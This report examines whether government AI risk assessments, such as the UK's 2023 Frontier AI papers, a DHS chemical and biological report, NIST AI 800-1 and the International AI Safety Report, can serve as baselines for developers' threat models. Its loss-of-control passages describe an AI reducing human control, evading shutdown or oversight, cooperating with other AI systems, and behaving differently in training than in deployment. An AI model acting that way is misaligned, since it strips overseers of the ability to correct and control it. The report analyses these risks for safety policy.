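# Government AI risk assessments as reference baselines for AI developers

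## What it means to use a government risk assessment as a baseline

A government AI risk assessment is a document on the capabilities or dangers of artificial intelligence that a government wrote, ordered or commissioned. Several have appeared since 2023, and they cover harms as grave as a biological attack or the sabotage of critical infrastructure. AI developers also assess their own models before release, and they largely decide for themselves which harms to look for and how much danger is too much. A reference baseline is an outside document that a developer takes as the agreed starting point for its own risk assessment and departs from only with stated reasons. Government assessments are obvious candidates, though governments have not usually written them for this purpose.

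### How developers assess danger

The assessments concern frontier AI, which the UK government's October 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 these were mostly the large language models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The models that count as frontier AI change as the field advances, so a 2023 statement about "frontier AI" describes systems that developers have since far surpassed.

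A developer's work on a particular danger starts with a threat model, an explicit account of how someone could cause a harm and what an AI model would change. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes how to build one. The developer identifies who might misuse the model, the sequence of tasks that leads to the harm, how the model's abilities affect each task, and the harm itself. It then estimates likelihood and impact, accounting for the tools attackers already have and the barriers they already face. The same ability can need more than one threat model. For example, a criminal gang and a nation state would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways. The sequence of tasks matters because a model may help with only a few of them. Someone with good written advice on making a weapon still has to obtain and handle the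 materials.

A developer derives a capability threshold from the threat model. This is the level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, compares twelve companies' policies and quotes many of their thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Google DeepMind says it sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then working out the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm along those paths.

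The next step, dangerous capability assessment, tests whether a model can do things that would make a serious harm more likely or worse. One such test is the uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it with, for example, only the internet. The difference between the groups' results measures how much the model helps. Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen and how accurately it answered LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

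Developers record all this in two kinds of published document. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which severe risks to test for, what thresholds to use, and what to do when a model reaches them. Meta's framework, for example, rules out release at the "high" risk level and stops development at "critical" if the company cannot reduce the risk. A system card reports the tests, risks and safeguards for a particular model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the cards for two 2025 models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Their developers added safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

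### The main government documents

The UK government published *Frontier AI* on 25 October 2023 to inform discussion at the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park the following week. It stated at the outset that the paper was not government policy.

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the same summit, is meant to give policymakers a shared account of the scientific evidence. A group of independent experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, produced editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

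The US Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote a 24-page report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the office completed the report in late April 2024 and made it public on 21 June. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for recommendations and an assessment of the AI models that might pose such risks.

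The guidance on managing misuse quoted above is NIST AI 800-1. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, a part of the federal standards agency NIST that was renamed CAISI in June 2025, issued drafts of these voluntary guidelines for developers in July 2024 and January 2025. NIST took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025 (NIST, 2025). Unlike the other three, the guidance mainly offers a method for finding and managing dangers, so a developer could follow it closely and still decide for itself which threats to consider.

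### Four uses, two of them baselines

The most limited use of a government risk assessment is to cite it as background. A developer might mention the International AI Safety Report in the introduction to its safety framework, as evidence that governments take biological risk seriously, and then design the same tests it would have designed without the report.

A developer can also consult the government body behind a document, for instance by asking specialists at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, to comment on the developer's plans. This may well have more effect than any citation, because government experts can know things about weapons that no public paper contains, and their advice might change a threshold considerably. But the developer is then using advice rather than the document, and an outsider who has only the document cannot check the result against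 that advice. The government body is also not always the document's author. UK AISI staff served in the secretariat of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, but an independent writing team had full discretion over the content, according to Bengio and colleagues.

A developer can go further and adopt a document's scenarios as its threat models. Suppose a government paper describes a novice who makes a known chemical weapon with a chatbot's guidance. The developer would then build tests around that novice and the steps the paper describes, or explain why it left the scenario out.

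Adopting a document's thresholds goes further still, because the government then decides which result triggers safeguards. Clear cases are hard to find, partly because there are few thresholds to adopt. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes a recommendation in the Homeland Security report that the federal government create evaluation standards, including thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". The recommendation does not supply those thresholds. OpenAI does use a government classification in one place. Its "Critical" threshold for biology refers to a novel agent comparable to those in Class A, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's category for especially dangerous pathogens. But the category only classifies pathogens, and OpenAI decided on its own how much help from a model would be too much.

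A government risk assessment is a baseline in the full sense only if a developer adopts its scenarios or thresholds. If the government later rewrites the assessment, that developer has to revise its tests or explain why it will not. A developer that only cited the assessment can update a footnote, and one that only consulted the officials responsible for it may have nothing to change.

### Why want a common baseline

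The most obvious reason to use a government risk assessment as a baseline is to make developers' results comparable. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared contain capability thresholds, but their wording differs enough that two developers could test equally dangerous models, report honestly, and reach opposite conclusions. Google DeepMind's first CBRN threshold concerns the additional harm that attackers with low to medium resources could do, compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, by contrast, advises developers to count existing AI models among the tools that an attacker already has. A 2021 baseline captures all the help that AI has come to give since then, while a baseline that includes existing models captures only what the new model adds. If each release adds only a little, AI could become much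 more helpful to attackers over time without any single model crossing the second kind of threshold.

A developer that chooses which threats to assess could also let self-interest shape the choice. Bengio and colleagues note the argument that developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk assessment, and they report that there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Developers do choose different threats. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's do not. This does not prove that any company avoided an awkward subject, since people disagree in good faith about which dangers are likely. A common baseline would at least oblige a company to give its reasons for leaving a threat out.

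The third attraction is access to intelligence. Information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute observes, and a software company may lack the expertise to judge such a threat and have no way to get it. Government agencies can study these threats in classified settings. The Homeland Security report listed companies' "inconsistent access" to chemical and biological expertise as a factor that raises the risk. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office that wrote it, told FedScoop that the developers all wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job." This is probably the strongest argument for a government baseline, although governments are least likely to publish the knowledge that companies most lack.

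### Why a developer might prefer its own

The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that the company that first builds a model has the most insight into its design, development and baseline capabilities. The company can test the model during training, months before a government sees it, and may notice an ability that isn't covered by any published scenario.

A developer's own threat models can also be more detailed than a government assessment. Meta's framework breaks one outcome, the spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to less skilled attackers, into separate scenarios. One scenario depends on whether small groups can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols, which is specific enough for a tester to work with. A general survey has to cover far more ground, and the UK government described its 2023 paper as "by no means conclusive" and "the start of a conversation".

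The third consideration is speed. Bengio and colleagues say that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, but about a year separated the two editions of their own report. Companies can revise their documents faster. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's safety framework dated between February and May 2026, and a further one since. Quick revision lets a company respond to new evidence, but it also lets the company move a threshold that one of its models is about to reach.

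If developers all use the same government assessment as a baseline, they may all miss whatever the government missed. Separate threat models give some protection against this, but only if they are developed independently.

These objections apply to a baseline that developers must follow without exception. They are much weaker against one that lets developers depart from it if they give reasons, because a developer that knows something the government does not can say so, at least in outline. The NIST draft already allows this for its own recommendations. A developer may use other practices and can document why they work at least as well. It is hard to get companies to write down their reasons when the guidance is voluntary.

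### What developers promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the closest thing to a general promise on the subject. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted them at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined since. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

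Paragraph II of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as preserved by AGORA, says that companies "should" define these thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". The UK government's press release used the firmer "will take input" but kept "as appropriate", and the text does not specify who decides what is appropriate. Of the four uses, paragraph II describes consultation, since input is much less than approval and need not come from a document.

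"Home government" also has a narrow meaning: the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that is the US government, and for Mistral AI, it is the French government. The paragraph does not direct American developers to the UK's 2023 paper. The companies should also align their thresholds with relevant international agreements that their home governments are party to, but none of the four documents is such an agreement.

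Other paragraphs are more useful to an outsider. Under paragraph I, risk assessments should consider the results of evaluations by home governments, again as appropriate. Paragraph II also calls for companies to explain how they decided on their thresholds, and that explanation should show any use of a government document. Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks, so a company that involved no government can comply by saying so. Paragraph VII concerns what developers share with trusted actors, such as their home governments, when the information is too sensitive to publish. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) discusses this kind of sharing.

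A developer that relies on a government assessment therefore does so by choice. Both the developer and anyone reviewing its work have to satisfy themselves that the assessment is good enough to rely on.

### The order of checks

The reader first needs to know who wrote the document and whether the government stands behind its content or merely paid for it. The reader then needs to know whether the document is still current, especially if it is American, because a new president can revoke the order that produced it. If it is still current, the reader needs to know whether it contains the government's findings or only a public summary of secret ones.

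The next check is where the evidence came from. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, for instance, bases its concern about biological weapons partly on developers' own tests, so a company that adopts such a finding may be repeating its own conclusion or a competitor's. The age of the evidence is best checked after its source, because the relevant date is when the tests were run, which can be much earlier than when the report was published. A claim that passes all five checks still describes danger only in general terms. The developer still has to turn it into a threat model with a specific attacker, a sequence of steps and a result that a test could show.

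## What the UK, Homeland Security and NIST documents contain

A threat model has six parts worth looking for: the actor, the route to harm, the bottleneck that stops the actor now, what AI would add, the size of the harm, and its likelihood. The UK and Homeland Security documents supply some of these in general terms, while NIST AI 800-1 mostly leaves them to the developer.

### The UK papers of October 2023

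The UK government published three papers together. The accompanying press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, presents them as one report, so a citation of "the UK frontier AI paper" can be ambiguous. The main one is the discussion paper, whose PDF edition, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), has 45 pages and 279 notes. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), by the Government Office for Science, covers the period to 2030. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is much shorter, is based partly on intelligence, and goes only to 2025.

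The discussion paper reviews published research and reports no tests by the government itself. Eight outside experts commented on the paper. The UK government wrote that it had focused on evidence for risks, and acknowledged that some experts thought some of those risks were overstated. Developers therefore can't assume that the paper's emphasis reflects the evidence as a whole.

The paper describes the AI models of 2023, which could write working code and pass undergraduate exams but also stated falsehoods with confidence. AI agents, which are models equipped with tools and left to carry out a series of steps, often got stuck in loops. The paper's explanation of why a model may be more capable than it appears in tests is less dated. Better prompts can raise a model's performance, and so can tools such as web browsers, software that helps it correct its own mistakes, further training on specialised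 data, and cooperation with other AI systems. These methods all need far less computing power than the original training, so many people could apply them to a model they can get hold of. A developer that tests only the bare model may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with it.

The paper also describes the limits of forecasting what a model will be able to do. Researchers had found that a model's skill at predicting the next word improves predictably with more computing power and data, and the computing power used for training had grown 55-million-fold in a decade. But nobody could reliably predict which abilities a larger model would gain, so a company cannot infer from the overall trend that its next model will lack a particular dangerous skill.

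Before discussing particular risks, the paper lists conditions that could make many of them worse. For example, users could often get past a model's safeguards with simple tricks, and anyone with a copy of an openly released model could cheaply remove its safety features. There were no established standards for safety testing. Companies also lacked a full incentive to prevent harms that fall mostly on other people, which the government compared to the problem of carbon emissions. The points about safeguards matter for a threat model because they affect whether an attacker can use an ability that the developer has tried to block.

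#### Societal harm and misuse

The risks fall under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The societal harms are a polluted information environment, disruption of the labour market, and bias. These are hard to include in a threat model because most of them have no attacker. For example, a hiring system that disadvantages some applicants because of its training data does harm without anyone intending it.

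The misuse chapter covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, with only about a page on biology and chemistry. Models could give instructions suited to the user, help design and troubleshoot experiments, and direct laboratory robots. They could also make specialised biological design tools easier to use. The government judged that the systems of the day had a limited effect and said that significant barriers remained for novel laboratory work.

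On the same page, the paper acknowledges that it was unclear whether frontier models added anything to existing tools such as web search, because studies did not yet control for that. The chapter opens with the claim that frontier AI "will almost certainly continue to lower the barriers to entry" for less sophisticated attackers. The two statements are compatible, since the second is broader and looks to the future. But a company using the paper as a baseline could quote either one alone, and the two quotations would give very different impressions of what the government thought about weapons.

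The cyber pages are more concrete, describing models advising unskilled attackers, saving skilled ones time, writing more persuasive phishing messages, and powering malware that stays harmless until it finds its intended victim. Some of the evidence came from actual use, with people on underground hacking forums claiming that ChatGPT had helped them recreate malware in different programming languages. The help was still limited because models often gave wrong or useless answers. The government left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run, though it thought defence might lag at first.

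On disinformation, the paper cites an experiment with the language model GPT-3 in which people identified AI-written text correctly about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. A threat model for an influence campaign would need to estimate how many people would believe the text or change their behaviour, which the experiment didn't measure.

#### Loss of control and expert disagreement

The discussion paper is structured most like a threat model where it covers loss of control. People might gradually hand important decisions to AI systems and find it hard to take them back. Alternatively, an AI system might actively reduce human control, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious person's instructions or from a goal that the developer never intended. Because the paper treats disposition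 and ability as separate requirements, a developer can look for evidence of each.

Some early evidence suggested that language models could influence people's views. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a model that had its own slant, and afterwards they agreed with that slant considerably more often. No system of the time could copy itself, persist and adapt on the internet without human help, although agents could do some of the relevant tasks. The government called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

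The paper mostly handles such disputes by reporting both sides. Many experts thought losing control was very unlikely, and many thought it was a real possibility. The paper doesn't estimate how many held each view or say whose arguments were better. In one place it makes the disagreement look sharper than it is. It contrasts some surveys, in which the median machine learning researcher gave human-level AI a better than 10% chance by 2035, with the many researchers who did not expect it within twenty years. Someone could hold both views, because people don't expect something to happen when they give it a 10% chance.

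Annex A gives the dates by which experts consulted by the Government Office for Science expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. Their answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The office added that many of those who predicted it soon had a commercial interest in the technology. That is a reason for caution about the early dates, but it doesn't establish which estimate to use instead.

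#### The two annexes

For Annex A, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 and combined their views with desk research. It built five scenarios for 2030 by varying AI capability, who controls and can access the technology, how well safety measures work, how widely people use it, and relations between countries. In one scenario, open-source agents become surprisingly capable and intelligence services discover terrorist groups trying to use them for biological weapons. In another, narrow but effective systems put many people out of work. The remaining three concern widespread criminal misuse, a company that appears to have built artificial general intelligence, and a decade in which AI falls short of expectations.

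The office wrote these scenarios so that policymakers could try out proposals against difficult futures. It deliberately left out new government interventions and largely benign futures. The terrorist scenario doesn't describe the steps the groups take or where they would fail without AI, so a developer would have to supply nearly all the details to turn it into a test.

Another part of Annex A is easier to use. It lists abilities that experts thought would make an existential threat more likely:

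- acting autonomously
- evading shutdown or human oversight
- cooperating with other capable AI systems
- situational awareness, which could lead a model to behave differently in training than in use
- improving itself

The office noted that no universally agreed measures existed, so a developer could test for each ability but would still have to decide how much of it is too much.

Annex B is the only one of the UK papers that gives a numerical scale for its probability terms. "Highly unlikely" means 10–20%, "unlikely" 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90%, and "almost certain" 95–100%. The UK government judged that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025, which on this scale means a 25–35% chance that it would, higher than most people would infer from the word "unlikely" alone.

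The annex also ranks digital harms such as cyberattacks and fraud as the risks most likely to occur by 2025 and the highest in impact. It predicts that criminals will adopt the technology about as fast as everyone else. Terrorists might use it for propaganda, recruitment and planning, but their dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly remain an impediment" to sophisticated physical attacks. For weapons, the annex lists the remaining barriers as acquiring components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing rather than reading. Those barriers had been falling, and AI "could accelerate this trend".

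That last phrase is not on the scale. The probabilities in Annex B are mostly for broad trends, and none is for the success of a particular kind of attack. A developer could cite the annex to support the claim that weaker attackers would become more capable, but not to estimate the chance that one of them would carry out a biological attack.

The UK papers recommend little beyond further research. Annex A lists measures that governments or companies could consider, including safety assessments and mandatory reports of large training runs, but the office made clear that it was not setting policy. Annex B excludes military uses. The discussion paper excludes powerful specialised systems such as AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, except where a general model might help someone use them. A company that builds biological design tools would therefore find little in it about its own products.

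### The Homeland Security report of 2024

The Homeland Security report is shorter and narrower. Its title refers to all CBRN threats, but the report concentrates on chemical and biological ones. In *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, Nover quotes two reasons from Callahan, whose office wrote the report. AI had advanced further in chemistry and biology, and some models had already absorbed chemical and biological formulas. The Department of Energy, which specialises in nuclear matters, was preparing a separate classified report. The Homeland Security report is therefore probably the wrong basis for a developer's assessment of nuclear risk.

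The office worked mainly by consultation. In an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), a podcast, Callahan said that her staff had talked to every major developer of large language models, and to foreign allies, trade associations, think tanks and academics. They then repeatedly took their findings to the other federal agencies. Consultation is a reasonable way to learn what specialists believe and what companies are doing, but establishing how much a model helps someone to make a weapon requires an experiment.

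#### Barriers to entry and gaps in regulation

According to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the report found that publicly available AI tools could make it easier to find information on the composition, development and delivery of chemical and biological weapons. Access to a laboratory remained a hurdle, but cloud labs, where customers run experiments remotely, might let someone develop parts of a weapon without their own laboratory, and possibly without revealing their identity.

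This is the most useful finding for a threat model because it connects a bottleneck to a way around it. It also shows that the risk depends on more than the AI model, since the same model would be less dangerous if cloud labs checked their customers well.

According to Axios' *DHS* (2024), the report also describes some chemical and biological models as having high failure rates, inventing results or relying on doubtful data. The office expected further development to improve their accuracy. A developer that treated these errors as a reason for less concern would therefore need to check whether each new model still makes them.

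Press coverage emphasized the warnings. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the report's warning that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland". Callahan was calmer, telling the Washington AI Network that AI had "not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier" and that working on the report had left her less worried. But she expected AI to lower barriers for everyone, including attackers, and wanted safeguards in place before that happened. The report's warnings therefore concern a change its lead official expected, and a developer that presented them as a finding about the models of 2024 would be overstating them.

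The first regulatory finding is that the US has no overarching legal framework for AI research and development. FedScoop reported that responsibility was spread across agencies, which made it harder to share information. The office also thought that known weaknesses in chemical and biological security rules, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research more likely, whether or not anyone intended harm. Callahan gave Nover an example of a missing rule, saying it would be "great" to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in force.

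But she was not asking for new powers at first. Existing laws on export controls, intellectual property and technology transfer gave the government several ways to act, and officials could go back to Congress if they found gaps. She saw the scattered rules as both a weakness and a strength.

#### Who the recommendations are for

Most of the reported recommendations concern government agencies or laboratories rather than AI developers. The office wanted federal guidance on keeping sensitive biological and chemical data out of public databases that AI could train on. It also wanted more oversight of remote-controlled laboratories and common rules across agencies on what to classify. It suggested that biological laboratories each appoint an official to oversee the step where a digital design becomes a physical product.

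A smaller group of recommendations concerns developers. MeriTalk lists protections against the theft or leakage of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and tighter limits on access to specialised tools for biological design and for planning chemical synthesis. The office also called for a standard framework under which outsiders would test models before release and developers would report hazards afterwards. It suggested that model testers who pass background checks or hold security clearances be trained on specific high-risk materials.

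Callahan wanted the government to give private companies guidelines, benchmarks and "baselines" for testing their own models, rather than test the models itself. She expected the new AI Safety Institute to turn specialist knowledge into unclassified material they could use. She compared the situation with online advertising in the early 2000s, when companies signed up to voluntary principles and each applied them in its own way. She told the Washington AI Network that the result was "a race to the bottom".

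The report calls for a baseline but is not a very detailed one itself. The coverage quotes no estimate of casualties or probability of an attack. Callahan described weapons of mass destruction in general as low in probability and high in impact. Open-source models were not a focus, because she thought the data that went into a model mattered more than how a company released it.

### NIST AI 800-1, step by step

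The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft has 21 pages of main text and five appendices. It covers deliberate misuse of large general-purpose models, including their use to make sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. It does not cover accidents or smaller specialised models, though the institute acknowledges that people can misuse those models too.

The draft has seven objectives and 20 practices for meeting them. Each practice comes with recommendations and a list of records that would show whether a company had followed it. Although the draft is voluntary, outside reviewers can use these lists to decide which records to request.

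#### Identifying threats

Before training a model, the developer forecasts the model's abilities by studying "proxy models", which are models already in use that have similar abilities. It gathers evidence on how people misuse these models and how well their safeguards hold up. If a weaker model already poses some risk, the developer should prioritize testing for that risk in the stronger one. An uncertain forecast is a reason to test more often during development.

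Next, the developer lists threat profiles, the institute's term for threat models. It can base them on real data, case studies or expert opinion, and it should plan how to add new ones as research reveals them. It should also record how it chose the profiles and why it judged the coverage adequate. A company that used a government assessment as a baseline would probably say so in this record, and it could also explain there why it left out any of the government's scenarios.

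#### Estimating the risk

The developer then estimates likelihood and impact for each profile, counting only marginal risk, which is the risk the new model adds beyond existing tools. It should consider how many people might want to cause the harm, what motivates them, and whether the model would let them act more cheaply or on a larger scale. It should also compare its past predictions with what happened after similar models came out, a check that is easy to overlook but is one of the few ways to find out whether its estimates are accurate.

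The draft doesn't give a scale for likelihood or impact, or a formula for combining them, so two companies could follow every step and still produce estimates that aren't comparable.

The developer then plans its safeguards and decides how closely it must guard the model against theft. If safety depends on keeping the model confidential, the institute recommends building it only once the risk of unauthorised access is low enough, and pausing if that risk rises.

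Testing comes in stages. Quick automated tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are inconclusive or worrying, the developer moves to slower, more precise tests. Testers should get the best performance they can out of the model, and the developer should allow for any extra effort attackers could put in.

A separate practice covers red-teaming, in which specialists try to get around the safeguards as an attacker would. Because the real task may be too dangerous to attempt, they often work on a substitute. The substitute should be at least as easy as the real task, so that if a well-equipped team fails at it, an attacker would probably fail at the real task too.

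#### Setting limits

After adding safeguards, the developer assesses the remaining risk and decides whether and how to release the model. The institute suggests a "margin of safety" between the risk the developer measured and the risk it expects in the real world. For example, if a red team spends two weeks on a model and fails to misuse it, the developer should still treat the model as somewhat more dangerous than it appeared in the test, because attackers will have months and can share what they learn. The margin should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain.

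If the developer cannot manage the risk, it should consider more safeguards, a more limited release or a delay. An appendix adds that changing the development plan or delaying development may be appropriate.

None of this sets a capability threshold. A developer following NIST AI 800-1 has to document that the remaining risk was within "the organization's risk tolerances", which it sets itself, perhaps with some help from the law. A company can therefore follow the draft closely and still accept a risk that another company, or the government, would find intolerable. A company's statement that it followed the draft shows outsiders how it reached its decision, but not how much risk it accepted.

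The last two objectives concern what happens after release. The developer monitors for misuse, prepares to respond to incidents, and protects outside researchers who report problems in good faith. It publishes regular transparency reports and shares threat profiles with other companies where that is safe, partly to avoid duplicating work.

#### The chemical and biological appendix

The appendix on chemical and biological misuse comes closest to supplying the content of a threat model. It separates states from non-state actors and describes three kinds of non-state actor: an organised violent group with some money and perhaps access to facilities, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers can rate each on scientific skill, time, ability to obtain materials, and ability to get the most out of an AI model. The example scenarios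 are broader, covering the spread of a known transmissible agent, the release of a known agent that does not spread from person to person, and the design of a new agent.

The appendix also groups barriers by kind. Technical barriers include laboratory skill and troubleshooting, and operational ones include equipment, money and suppliers' checks on customers. Motivational barriers include never having thought of using such a weapon, or assuming that it is too difficult. A model could weaken a motivational barrier simply by making the task look manageable. The UK papers name only practical obstacles to making a weapon, so a developer working from them alone could easily miss motivational ones.

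A developer decides which scenarios to examine in detail by weighing how severe the harm would be, how much the model would help the actor, and how likely the model is to overcome the barrier in the actor's way. A model might help a less skilled person much more than a well-equipped professional laboratory, which may already be able to make a known pathogen.

The institute advises that uplift studies include enough participants to rule out a worrying effect. Analysts should look at the best performers as well as the average, because a few people who improve dramatically may pose the main danger. Instead of running such a study, smaller companies can compare their model with one that others have studied. For example, if a laboratory study has found that model A gives significant help, and model B does much worse than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, B's developer has some reason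 to think B's risk is manageable. The institute warns that tests much simpler than the misuse task often reveal little, because leading models already match human experts on them.

#### What changed between the drafts

The first draft also had seven objectives, but it focused on the companies that build models. When NIST announced the second draft, it said the main changes responded to comments from industry, academia and civil society. NIST put more weight on marginal risk, tried to make the guidance workable for developers of open models, and added a section on other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores. It also added the appendices on measurement methods and on chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

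The new appendices make the draft more useful as a baseline because they make it more specific. The added emphasis on marginal risk makes it less useful, because assessments depend more on what each developer chooses to compare its model with.

### How the three compare as threat models

The table shows how each document rates on the six parts of a threat model. "Usable" means a developer could adopt the content with little or no change. "General" means the document gives broad guidance, but a tester would have to supply the detail. "Method" means the document explains how to find the answer. The ratings for the Homeland Security report are based on press coverage and Callahan's interviews.

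| Part of a threat model | UK papers | Homeland Security report | NIST AI 800-1, second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | General: criminals, terrorists, activists and lone actors | General: "malign actors" | Usable for chemistry and biology: three non-state profiles and ways to rate them |
| Route to harm | General: kinds of attack, with few steps | General: from information to remote laboratory work | Method: list the chain of tasks, starting from broad example scenarios |
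| Present bottleneck | General: materials, equipment and tacit knowledge | General: laboratory access, which cloud labs may weaken | Method: check for technical, operational and motivational barriers |
| What AI adds | General for cyberattacks, unresolved for weapons | General: easier access to information, with no measurement | Method: marginal risk, uplift studies and comparison with other models |
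| Size of harm | General: a ranking of broad categories | Missing: only "high impact", for such weapons as a whole | Method: kinds of impact to consider, with no scale |
| Likelihood | General: a numerical scale, mostly for trends | Missing: only "low probability", for such weapons as a whole | Method: an estimate for each threat profile |

The columns differ in kind, so adding up the ratings would not show which is best. A developer that doesn't know where to begin would get more from the UK papers' survey of dangers than from a procedure, but one already concerned about a specific danger would get more from NIST.

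Every column has little information on the size of harm. A developer has to decide which harms are severe enough to warrant a threshold, but none of the documents gives a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage that would qualify. Companies that put a figure on severity have to find it elsewhere or choose it themselves.

Officials could make the general entries in the first two columns specific by supplying more detail, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute expected them to do so. Its chemical and biological appendix envisages government agencies giving developers "appropriate threat profiles" to test against. It also suggests that detailed profiles, and risk estimates for particular scenarios, may be suitable only for a limited group. Outsiders might then see the general framework a developer used but not the threat models.

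## How the International AI Safety Report is made and what it can supply

The International AI Safety Report draws on published research and lists its sources, so anyone can look up the evidence behind it. It comes out in successive editions, so a developer can see how its assessment of a risk changes. How much a developer can rely on the report depends on who controls the text and how strong the evidence is for each risk.

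### Who writes it and who decides

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 30 countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the work and provided a secretariat from its AI institute, now UK AISI, according to the UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Staff at Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio is affiliated with, now share the secretariat's work.

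The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for the first report. They gave the chair, Bengio, the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. The secretariat could advise him on whom to appoint, and it coordinated edits after governments' nominees had commented.

Those nominees form the Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, the panel had one member from each of 29 countries, not including the United States, and one each from the UN, the EU and the OECD. It gives only technical feedback. The 2024 rules required the panel to meet at least twice and to see a near-final draft. If members still disagreed, Bengio decided, and a member could ask for a footnote or appendix recording the other view.

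The report has fewer authors than its publicity suggests. The UK government describes the first full report as "written by 100 AI experts", and publicity for the second gives similar figures. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues put the writing team at just over 30 people, mostly from universities and research organisations. The larger number includes people who advised or commented, such as the panel and a group of senior researchers.

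Outside specialists review the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the panel, the senior advisers, civil society groups and companies for comment. The writers decide which comments to accept. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A developer that adopts the report as an outside baseline may therefore have commented on it before publication.

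The UK government wrote that there was "no industry or government influence" over the content of the first full report. "No control" would probably be more accurate, since companies commented on that edition too and British officials ran the secretariat. The companies' comments aren't evidence that any finding was softened, but they do mean that the report isn't a baseline produced without any involvement from the companies it will be applied to.

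The 2026 edition also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. So a developer can attribute a finding to the writing team, but not to Britain or to Bengio personally.

### The editions so far

| Date | Edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Interim report | Existing research on AI capabilities and risks |
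| 29 January 2025 | First full report | Capabilities, a broad range of risks, and ways to reduce them |
| 15 October 2025 | First key update | New capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| November 2025 | Second key update | Technical safeguards and companies' risk management |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full report | Capabilities, "emerging risks" and risk management |

The UK government (2024) published the interim report just before the Seoul summit, and the first key update followed in 2025 (Australian government, *First key update*, 2025). The second full report, by Bengio and colleagues, has about 220 pages and 1,451 references and covers evidence published before December 2025. There appears to be no later edition as of early December 2026.

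A citation needs to specify the edition, because the report's scope has changed. The first full report, from 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, while the second concentrates on risks from the most advanced capabilities. A company that cites the report on privacy should therefore cite the 2025 edition. That edition's page on the UK government's website is labelled "withdrawn", which could mislead a reviewer. The government added the label because the report had moved to its own website, and didn't retract the findings.

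A separate body with a confusingly similar purpose has published newer material. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's first report, of 1 July 2026, which covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety. In September the panel published a brief on a single incident. Neither document is an edition of the International AI Safety Report.

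### Three questions

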